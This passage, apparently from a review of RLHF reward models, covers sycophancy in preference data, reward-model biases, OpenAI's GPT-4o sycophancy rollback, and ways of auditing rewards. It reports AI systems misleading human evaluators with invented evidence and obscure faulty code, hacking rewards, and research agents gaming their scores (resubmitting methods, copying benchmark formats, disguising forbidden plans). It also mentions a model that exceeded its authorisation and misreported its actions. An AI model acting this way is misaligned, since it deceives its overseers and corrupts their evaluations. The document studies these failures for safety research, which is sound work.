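| Preferred response was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| More minus less, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| More minus less, valid factual claims (points) | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| More minus less, invalid moral or personal claims (points) | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

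Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the general preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which counts against the idea that annotators simply like flattery. But in Chatbot Arena the preference for agreeing with invalid moral claims is large, which is a reason for concern about that dataset. The researchers also acknowledge that a reward model may learn from valid claims that agreement is good in general, and then favor agreeing with users who are wrong, which could happen even if every label were correct.

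Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason datasets might differ. They expect more bias when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses the better response, since someone with a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that shares it. Chatbot Arena fits this pattern, but it also differs from Community Alignment in its users, prompts and models, so comparing the two doesn't test the idea.

### When training increases agreement

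Shapira and colleagues give an exact condition for training to increase agreement on a prompt where the user is wrong. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the user, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) over those responses, m₀ the same average over the responses that correct the user, and Z the average over all responses. Then

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always corrects the user, so training raises agreement less in a model that is confident of the facts. But agreement can still rise sharply if m₁ is much larger than m₀. The same formula gives the rise in invented quotations from 2% to 99.8%, because m₁ was 22,000 times as large as m₀.

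When β is large and training changes the policy only slightly, agreement rises if agreeing responses have a higher average score than correcting ones. If annotators' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, this depends on whether the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one are positive. Weak training can therefore reduce agreement even if annotators usually prefer it in most pairs. Suppose they prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is outstanding. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, so agreement would fall.

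The researchers tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling then increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

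Training can therefore reduce sycophancy on most questions while amplifying it on a substantial minority. The responses came from a model instructed to agree or disagree, so they may be more clear-cut than those a policy would normally give.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in real training runs by testing saved versions of three open model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. The tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers when the user objected, sided with the user's opinions, or flattered people who asked for advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score that they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. For Tülu 3, it raised agreement with users' opinions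 from 84.8% to 92.0%, but reduced the rate of abandoning correct answers from 50.9% to 45.1%.

This is good evidence that preference labels are not the main source of sycophancy in these models. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning against a reward model, because all three families used DPO or a related method for preference training. Much of their fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come from people's labels by that route. The labels did lean towards agreement. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each response activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy, and the preferred responses scored higher on average than the rejected ones in all three families.

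### Persuading evaluators that wrong answers are right

If annotators reward a convincing argument for a wrong answer, the policy may learn to argue more convincingly without getting more answers right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

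For the story questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually checked programs by writing a few simple tests. They recruited 35 people to judge answers to the story questions, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience to judge programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators did not know whether a response came from the model before or after training.

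| | Story questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Story questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in responses judged correct | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong responses judged correct, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. Afterward, they invented more convincing evidence from the story and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness on their part doesn't explain the programming result.

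The experiment has a serious problem, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected its code for ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models were never given the story. They received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward the correct answer only for how it sounded. The policy received a shortened story that, by GPT-4o's estimate, lacked information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. When the critics ran the original code, the trained policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

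They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both models the full story, switching to Llama 3.1 and letting the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from the story. But even without it, the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur, so that pattern also depended on the model or the prompting.

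Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two experiments. In the programming task, the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

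A reward model that isn't given the story is an extreme case of an annotator who can't check an answer. The original experiment is therefore useful evidence about what a policy may learn when the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But most developers would give the reward model the text that the question is about, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

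### Biases in recent reward models

Reward models have improved since those experiments, but Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found several of the same faults in current ones. They tested four recent reward models and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. Three of the recent models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose developers used light human guidance to curate millions of labels.

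To measure length bias, researchers gave each reward model a correct and an incorrect solution of about equal length to a school mathematics problem. They then had a language model expand the correct solution from about 170 words to about 480. They also tested correct answers that began with "I'm not entirely sure", and cases where the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Reward model | Prefers the correct solution, normal length | Prefers the correct solution, expanded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
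|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23 points | 24% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27 points | 31% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 23 points | 58% |

The last column counts only questions that the reward model got right without the user's suggestion. The Llama version of Skywork favored the user's suggestion on 31% of these questions, even though it led a major reward-model benchmark at the time.

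The older model seems to have scored the mathematics almost entirely by length, favoring longer answers. The recent ones favor shorter answers, probably because their developers overcorrected for that preference. A policy trained against them might learn to leave out useful steps.

When both answers to a mathematics question were wrong, the Llama version of the Skywork reward model rated the answer that admitted uncertainty above the confident one less than 1% of the time. A policy trained on that reward would have little incentive to admit that it might be wrong.

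Fein and colleagues also found that the position of the correct answer in a list affected the scores, and that reward models slightly favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models. The average correlation with style was about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations.

Some of these biases were easy to reduce. The researchers compared a reward model's internal activations on, say, long and short versions of an answer, and subtracted the average difference from its calculations. This raised AllenAI's accuracy on expanded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, and a similar correction almost eliminated the penalty for sounding unsure. General accuracy, averaged over the five models, fell by less than a point. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because it made the reward model less likely to side with users who were right as well as those who were mistaken.

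These tests show that the biases exist in reward models, but not where they came from. Annotators, AI labellers and the underlying language models could each have contributed. Most of the questions also had checkable answers, so the size of the biases on open-ended writing is less certain.

### Whether better labels can repair the reward

Defenders of human labelling can reply that the problem is careless labelling, which clearer instructions, expert annotators and better tools would fix. Community Alignment offers some support, since its annotators showed almost no general preference for agreement and slightly preferred responses that resisted invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of annotators and checking before training that the data contain enough cases where the user is wrong. They did not test these recommendations by training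 policies on the different datasets.

Sharma and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the effect of instructions. They prefixed everything the Claude 2 reward model scored with a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Best-of-N sampling with this prefix gave more truthful responses than without it. The reward model evidently had some ability to recognise truth that its usual scores didn't fully reflect. The result doesn't show whether annotators would respond as well to the same request.

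A few minutes of an expert's time may not provide an accurate reward. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code and spent about nine minutes on each program, but they still accepted nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs. When the researchers instead trained on the true reward, which for programming meant passing all of the roughly 34 tests per problem, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often.

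Assisted evaluation tries to help annotators judge responses better in the limited time they have. A language model might write test cases, criticise the response or argue the opposite side while the annotator decides. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such tools had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter here. A useful trial would give only some annotators the tool, train a reward model on each group's labels, and have people with plenty of time check the resulting policies.

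Replacing annotators with written rules carries a similar risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, then used those criteria to train a small policy. After 1,000 steps, the policy agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than policies trained on criteria that played down the same values. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, so the result shows only that it can happen.

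Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward directly when the labels can't be fixed. When β · ln(m₁/m₀) is positive, they subtract it from the score of each response that agrees with a false belief, which is just enough to stop training from increasing agreement. For the invented quotations, the penalty is exactly 1.0. The method is difficult to apply because the developer needs software that can recognise the fault reliably, even after the policy has begun to exploit the software's mistakes. The researchers have not trained a policy with this penalty.

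Whatever the method, a partial repair may not be enough. To keep invented quotations below 10% of responses at β = 0.1, the developer would have to reduce the overrating from 1.0 to about 0.17. Annotators now prefer a response with an invented quotation to an otherwise equal one 73% of the time, and that rate would have to fall to 54% or less. Measuring the rate on 400 relevant pairs would give a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. It would take about 10,000 random pairs to find that many, so the developer would have to look for them deliberately. Annotators would also need the original documents to check the quotations.

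## Whether automated checks can replace human evaluation

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how a fault in the reward got past both automated and human checks.

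OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and the developers choose the weight of each. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

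Small changes can easily add up. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.25 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.1. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the ideal policy gives the honest answer 92% of the time before any change, 82% after any one of them and 38% after all three. Testing each change separately would not show that together they make the model flatter people most of the time.

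Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed datasets and ran an A/B test that gave a small number of users the new version. Both sets of results looked good. Experts inside the company also talked to the model. They did not identify sycophancy as a problem, but some worried about the model's tone and felt that its behaviour was slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although some of the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the good test results against the concerns of a few testers and launched the model.

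OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The thumbs-up ratings were human input too, so this was not simply a failure of automation. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour more agreeable responses. The A/B test counted the same kind of rating, so it partly measured how well training had taught the model to produce responses that users immediately liked. More ratings from the same users would have made the result look more certain.

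The expert testers were also people, but they used the model for longer and judged it against OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour. Their evidence was still hard to act on. OpenAI doesn't report how many of them felt uneasy, or how often similar unease about earlier models had proved groundless.

OpenAI then committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is a qualitative judgement and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let some users try models early. In September 2026 the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model exceeded its authorisation and misreported its actions in internal tests, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

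### What the usual checks measure

| Check | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | How often the reward model predicts annotators' choices on pairs outside its training data | Errors the annotators share; rare faults; responses the policy learns to give later |
| Reward-model benchmark | How often the reward model ranks the better response first in a fixed public test | Faults outside the test; the size of score gaps; the policy's new responses |
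| AI judge | Which of two policies' responses a language model prefers | Biases that the judge and the reward model share |
| A/B test | Which version users rate highly and keep using | Harm that users enjoy or notice only later |
| Expert testing | Whether experienced people find a fault in conversation | Rare faults, and faults the testers can't recognise |

Reward-model benchmarks are popular because they need no reinforcement learning or new human labels. RewardBench, for example, pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt, and the reward model gets a point when it scores the better one higher. A low score is an easily obtained warning that a reward model is poor, but a high score is less informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced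 the weakest policy.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving the KL penalty coefficient β. At β = 0.1, a score gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by about 55, and a gap of 0.8 by nearly 3,000. Two reward models with identical benchmark results can therefore produce very different policies.

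AI judges have the advantage of reading responses from the trained policy, but a judge may favour the same features as the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which corrects five known biases, such as towards length and bold text, lists this among its limitations. Lamparth and colleagues advise using a judge that doesn't use the training criteria. If the reward and the judge both score sympathetic openings highly, a policy that starts every answer with sympathy will do well on both.

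### How correcting one bias can create another

Developers often fix a known bias by subtracting its estimated effect from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g · f(x, y)

Here f measures a trait of the response, such as its length, and g is how strongly the score depends on that trait in a test set. The correction removes that dependence in the test set, so if f is length, a check for length bias on the same set passes automatically. But the correction also changes which of the remaining traits raise the policy's score most. If the policy moves to another unwanted trait and its responses get no better, or get worse, Lamparth and colleagues call the result reward bias substitution.

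Suppose a reward model overrates long answers by 0.4 and confident-sounding answers by 0.3, and the developer removes the 0.4. Two teams use this reward model with β = 0.1. In team A's starting policy, half of the answers are long and half sound confident, and the two traits are unrelated. In team B's, half of the answers are long and cautious, and the other half are short and confident. The ideal policies are:

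| | Team A, before correction | Team A, after | Team B, before correction | Team B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 98% | 50% | 73% | 5% |
| Confident answers | 95% | 95% | 27% | 95% |

Team A gets what it wanted, with fewer long answers and no change in confidence. Team B also gets shorter answers, but the caution had been in the long ones, so nearly all its answers now sound confident, whether or not they are right. Both teams used the same reward model, so any score calculated from that model on a fixed test set is the same for both.

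Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting policies for which the same correction has four different outcomes: a clean success, an improvement that introduces a new bias, one bias replaced by another, and an overcorrection that makes responses worse. Every score on the fixed test set is identical in all four cases. Knowing exactly how good each test response is doesn't help, because the policies differ in which responses they go on to give. The proof shows that a fixed test can't guarantee success, but it doesn't show how often corrections go wrong in practice.

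The researchers also produced the effect in real training runs. They trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters against the Skywork Llama reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four runs at each of three penalty levels, including zero. Between no penalty and the strongest one, the average response shortened from 204 tokens to 170 and accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge stayed the same, so a developer who looked only at those two results would have been satisfied.

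But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. The chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. Without the penalty, training had left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

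The direction of the change is plausible. Phrases that express doubt make answers longer, and Fein and colleagues had already found that this reward model gives lower scores to correct answers that sound unsure. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from overconfidence, and some of it may have come from cutting answers too short. It also used only one small policy and one reward model.

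It is also hard to predict which trait will change. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. In the training runs, a length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy, although this difference in length suggested that sycophancy would increase.

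Published corrections have similar problems. Lamparth and colleagues retested a length correction by Huang and colleagues on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N sampling chooses between responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt matters more. Within prompts, the four recent reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and three of them had a stronger correlation with length than before. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer responses. Lamparth and colleagues also retested a correction by Fein and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with theirs. It improved results for four of the five reward models.

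A review of 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning found that five made responses worse in at least one setting, counting two retests. Another 12 improved the trained policy's responses, but their developers had not measured enough other traits to rule out a new bias. For the remaining 13, nobody had measured whether the policy's responses improved. None of the 30 studies measured the trained policy's confidence. Many of these methods may work well, but the published evidence can't confirm it.

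Developers should test a correction to a reward model by examining the responses of a policy that uses it. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short training run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. Developers should then measure whether the responses are better, along with their length, confidence and sycophancy. They should also report how much the correction changed the spread of the reward scores.

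Automated checks can detect new biases only in the traits that someone has decided to measure. They also require a trustworthy measure of quality. An answer key provides one for trivia questions. For advice or creative writing, the obvious judges would be people who did not share the original annotators' bias, so human evaluation would still be needed.

### Automated searches for unknown biases

Software can help choose the traits. In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads two responses and proposes reasons why a reward model scored one of them higher, such as "restates more of the user's details". Another language model then edits both responses, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring one and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the reward model's scores rise and fall as the explanation predicts, the explanation passes. The researchers paired explanations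 that passed with ones that failed and used these preference pairs to train the explaining model with DPO, so no person had to label them.

On one reward model, 48% of the trained system's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's and 21% of those from an older method that uses a fixed list of traits. More than half of the system's explanations failed, but a developer can discard those automatically. The system also found six suspicious patterns in another reward model using just 50 pairs of responses, including padding, polished vocabulary, repeating the user's details back, and precise-looking estimates of uncertainty.

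He and colleagues also describe a system by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) in which language models repeatedly propose and test hypotheses about a reward model's biases. Such systems can examine far more responses than a team of people could read, and they aren't limited to biases that researchers already suspect.

To repair the reward models, He and colleagues took pairs from a preference dataset and added one of the suspicious patterns to the rejected response. They trained the reward models to keep preferring the originally preferred response. For comparison, they trained copies of each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

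| Reward model and test | Original | Ordinary preference data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral, resistance to exploits | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral, sycophancy part of that test | 77.6% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| FsfairX, resistance to exploits | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX, sycophancy part of that test | 68.6% | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| Skywork, resistance to exploits | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
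| Skywork, sycophancy part of that test | 79.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% |

More than half of the overall improvement came from adding ordinary preference data. But that data made all three reward models more vulnerable to sycophantic responses. Only the targeted data avoided this, and only in two of the three models. This is good evidence that knowing what to correct can be more useful than having more labels. It is weaker evidence that a policy trained on the repaired reward would behave better, because the scores come from fixed test sets, which Lamparth and colleagues showed can't settle that question.

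The method still used human judgement in several places. People chose the better response for the original preference labels, and the researchers reviewed the material that language models had produced. Someone also has to decide whether a pattern is a fault, because an honest statement of uncertainty deserves credit but an invented "80–90% confidence" does not. The edits can show that a reward model responds to expressions of uncertainty, but not how much it should.

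Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, searched for faults by training a policy to exploit them. This "hacker" tries to earn high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught by an "auditor", a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations. The two improve against each other. The auditor then helps to train an ordinary policy with the reward

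r′(x, y) = r(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

where A is the auditor's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the response is genuine, and γ sets how harshly training treats suspicious ones. With γ = 1, a response that scores 3.0 but has only a 10% chance of being genuine earns 0.3. (The rule needs a sensible zero point, because a suspicious response that scored −3.0 would rise to −0.3.)

Beigi and colleagues did test trained policies. With a Llama 3.1 model, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of sycophancy from 34% to 68%. With the auditor, the rate was 36%, and helpfulness was almost the same as after ordinary training. The rate of cheating on programming tests fell from 57% to 18%. They also found that a policy trained only to cheat at programming became more sycophantic, which is another reason to track faults that the training didn't target.

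The auditor still needed examples of genuine responses, which came from the preferred responses in existing preference data. The researchers also checked these responses against a separate standard for each task. Without that check, an auditor could learn to treat the annotators' mistakes as genuine quality. The researchers chose which three faults to study, and language models did some of the scoring, so the result also depends partly on their judgement.

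### Automated researchers and 28 human ones

The strongest case for automation so far comes from an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents did much of the work of improving a model's behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models. The problems included deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU and shared their results.

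Each problem had three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, a program measured the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, then calculated the fraction of it that the new method closed. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. This discouraged agents from improving one measure and neglecting the rest. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

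The agents improved the models on all ten problems, and Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Models trained with the agents' leading methods also beat the original models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, which supports Lamparth and colleagues' advice to track several traits. Most methods used the small model's own responses as training data. For power seeking, 95% of methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO, so agents can produce useful preference pairs without new ones from annotators.

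For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas, but these runs did no better than those in which agents chose their own direction.

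The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. People had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could see their scores and try again. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for the human ideas, but Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one.

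Cost is a stronger argument for automation. An agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding the GPU, while Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. A developer could reasonably use agents to find promising methods and have people refine them, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

In a separate test, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent improved an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best method, which used only about 2,400 training examples, reached 65% on an automated audit of the same ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. This doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training, because the early version had already had some alignment training and the agent had used the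 same audit to choose its method.

The agents also sometimes tried to cheat, which a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. The researchers excluded these attempts from their results. The 2.4% is a minimum because it includes only cases the monitor detected, and Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their intentions so clearly in their reasoning.

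People had still defined success by choosing the ten problems, the benchmarks and the abilities that a method must not damage. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. OpenAI was in that position in April 2025, when it had no release test for sycophancy. Even a good benchmark can be too narrow. The agents' sycophancy tests measured whether a model gives up the truth to agree with a user's stated belief. A model could pass all of them and still encourage an angry user to send a message they would regret, which is closer to what GPT-4o did.

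## A worked audit that separates disagreement, drift and reward error

Suppose a reward model predicts 72% of annotators' choices in its first test, but only 62% in the newest batch a few months later. These two figures alone don't show whether annotators have started to judge responses differently, the trained policy is producing pairs that divide people more evenly, or the reward model is scoring the policy's new responses badly.

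To tell these causes apart, the developer can have annotators relabel the old pairs. The percentages in this table are illustrative. The last column gives the accuracy ceiling, which is the highest accuracy possible with any single score.

| Cause of the fall | Old pairs, old labels | Old pairs, relabelled now | Pairs from the trained policy, labelled now | Ceiling on old and new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
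| Changed judgements | 72% | 62% | 62% | 80%, 80% |
| More contested pairs | 72% | 72% | 62% | 80%, 70% |
| Reward-model error | 72% | 72% | 62% | 80%, 80% |
| A mixture | 72% | 68% | 62% | 80%, 76% |

The worked example below uses the mixture.

### Setting up the comparison

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) develops this kind of decomposition for prediction models in general. In one example, a model that predicts who has a job is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Accuracy may be lower because Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to predict, because similar people have different chances of having a job there, or because Maryland has kinds of people who were rare in the training data. The second explanation can be tested only on kinds of people who live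 in both states. This test is easier with preference labels because annotators can judge the same pairs again.

The reward model must not have trained on the old pairs, or the 72% will be too high. The new pairs should come from the trained policy answering the same prompts, so that a change of topic doesn't affect the result. The same annotators should label both kinds of pair in the same sessions, in random order and without knowing which are which.

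The developer should also compare single labels with single labels. If annotators split 80–20 on every pair, a reward model that always picks the more popular response matches 80% of single labels but 94% of five-person majorities. Replacing old single labels with new majorities could therefore hide a real fall in the reward model's agreement with annotators.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a useful safeguard, running the test where there is no real difference to find. Here the developer could randomly split 1,600 relabelled old pairs in half. The reward model's accuracy on the two halves should differ by less than about 4.6 percentage points in 19 out of 20 such splits. A much larger gap would suggest a fault in the audit, such as duplicated pairs.

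### Where the ten points went

The reward model's choices on the old pairs haven't changed, so the fall from 72% to 68% must come from the labels. Ordinary inconsistency in labelling wouldn't cause it, because label changes towards and away from the reward model's choices would roughly cancel out.

However, careless labelling alone could reduce accuracy from 72% to 68%, if the new annotators guessed on 18% of the pairs. The developer should check labelling times and include a few pairs with an obvious answer before concluding that people's preferences have changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing the timing of any shift with changes to the instructions, the model version and the vendor's policies.

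Accuracy is another 6 points lower on the new pairs. Five annotators label a sample of pairs from each set, and their answers imply an accuracy ceiling of 80% for the old pairs and 76% for the new ones. The reward model is 12 points below the ceiling on the relabelled old pairs and 14 points below it on the new ones, so reward-model error accounts for about 2 of the 6 points. The other 4 or so come from the new pairs being more contested.

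Annotators may disagree more about the new pairs only because the trained policy gives two very similar answers. They should be able to say that two responses are about the same, so that the developer can separate near-duplicates from real disagreements.

This subtraction is approximate, partly because it depends on which pairs became contested. Suppose every old pair splits 80–20. An accuracy of 68% then means the reward model picks the more popular response in 80% of pairs. If it did equally well on new pairs that all split 76–24, its accuracy would be 65.6%. Contested pairs would then explain only 2.4 of the 6 points, and reward-model error the other 3.6. The 4–2 division is exact only if all the extra disagreement falls on pairs where the reward model picks the more popular response.

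Five labels also make a pair look less contested than it is. Five people can't divide evenly, so on a pair that splits the population 50–50, the larger side will have 69% of the labels on average. On an 80–20 pair the average is 81%, much closer to the true share. If 13% of pairs changed from 80–20 to 50–50, the true ceiling would fall by 4 points, but the average size of the larger side would fall by only 1.7. The developer should estimate how the true splits are distributed instead of using that average.

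There is also no way to know how people would have judged the new pairs a few months ago. If annotators have come to dislike long answers and the policy now writes more of them, the change in judgement could account for a drop of more than 4 points on the new pairs. The audit would attribute the drop beyond 4 points to contested pairs or reward-model error.

The calculation doesn't detect errors that annotators share. Suppose that 10% of the new pairs contain a correct answer and a confident wrong one, and that both the reward model and 80% of annotators prefer the wrong one. On those pairs the reward model's measured accuracy is 80%, which is also the ceiling, so its measured error is zero. If the developer corrected the reward model, its measured accuracy would fall to 20% on those pairs and by 6 points overall.

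### Reviewing the highest-scoring responses

To find shared errors, the developer needs people who can check the facts. They should have the source documents, be able to run any code, and not know how the reward model scored each response.

Auditors should look especially closely at responses with high rewards, because training makes those more common. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for how much a reward model's mistakes matter at different reward levels. Suppose, as a simplified case, that the starting model's responses are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1. One reward model ranks the better half in reverse order, and another does the same to the worse half. Both are otherwise correct, so both rank 75% of random pairs correctly. With β = 0.1, the formula implies that the ideal policy's responses beat the starting model's 60% of the time with the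 first reward model and 90% with the second.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the kind of response that such a review should catch. The reward model scored a long, multi-step mathematical answer higher than 99.8% of all responses, although the answer was wrong and ignored the required format. A random sample of 300 responses would contain, on average, fewer than one from the top 0.2%.

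A reasonable design is to review 300 responses from the top 5% by reward and 300 chosen at random from the same policy. If a fault affects 1% of the high-reward responses, the chance that none of the 300 has it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Suppose reviewers find serious factual errors in 12% of the high-reward responses and 4% of the random ones. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it means the reward model tends to score faulty responses higher. Reviewers should also report problems that aren't on their checklist.

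### How many pairs to label

For a single percentage p with a margin of error E, the number of pairs needed at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/E²

With p at 50%, which requires the most pairs, a margin of three points takes about 1,070.

People should also compare the current policy with the previous one, because a reward model can lose accuracy while the policy is still improving. To distinguish a win rate p₁ from an even split, p₀ = 50%, the formula is

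n = [1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]²/(p₁ − p₀)²

The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 comparisons.

Comparing 72% with 68% on two separate samples takes more:

n in each set = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

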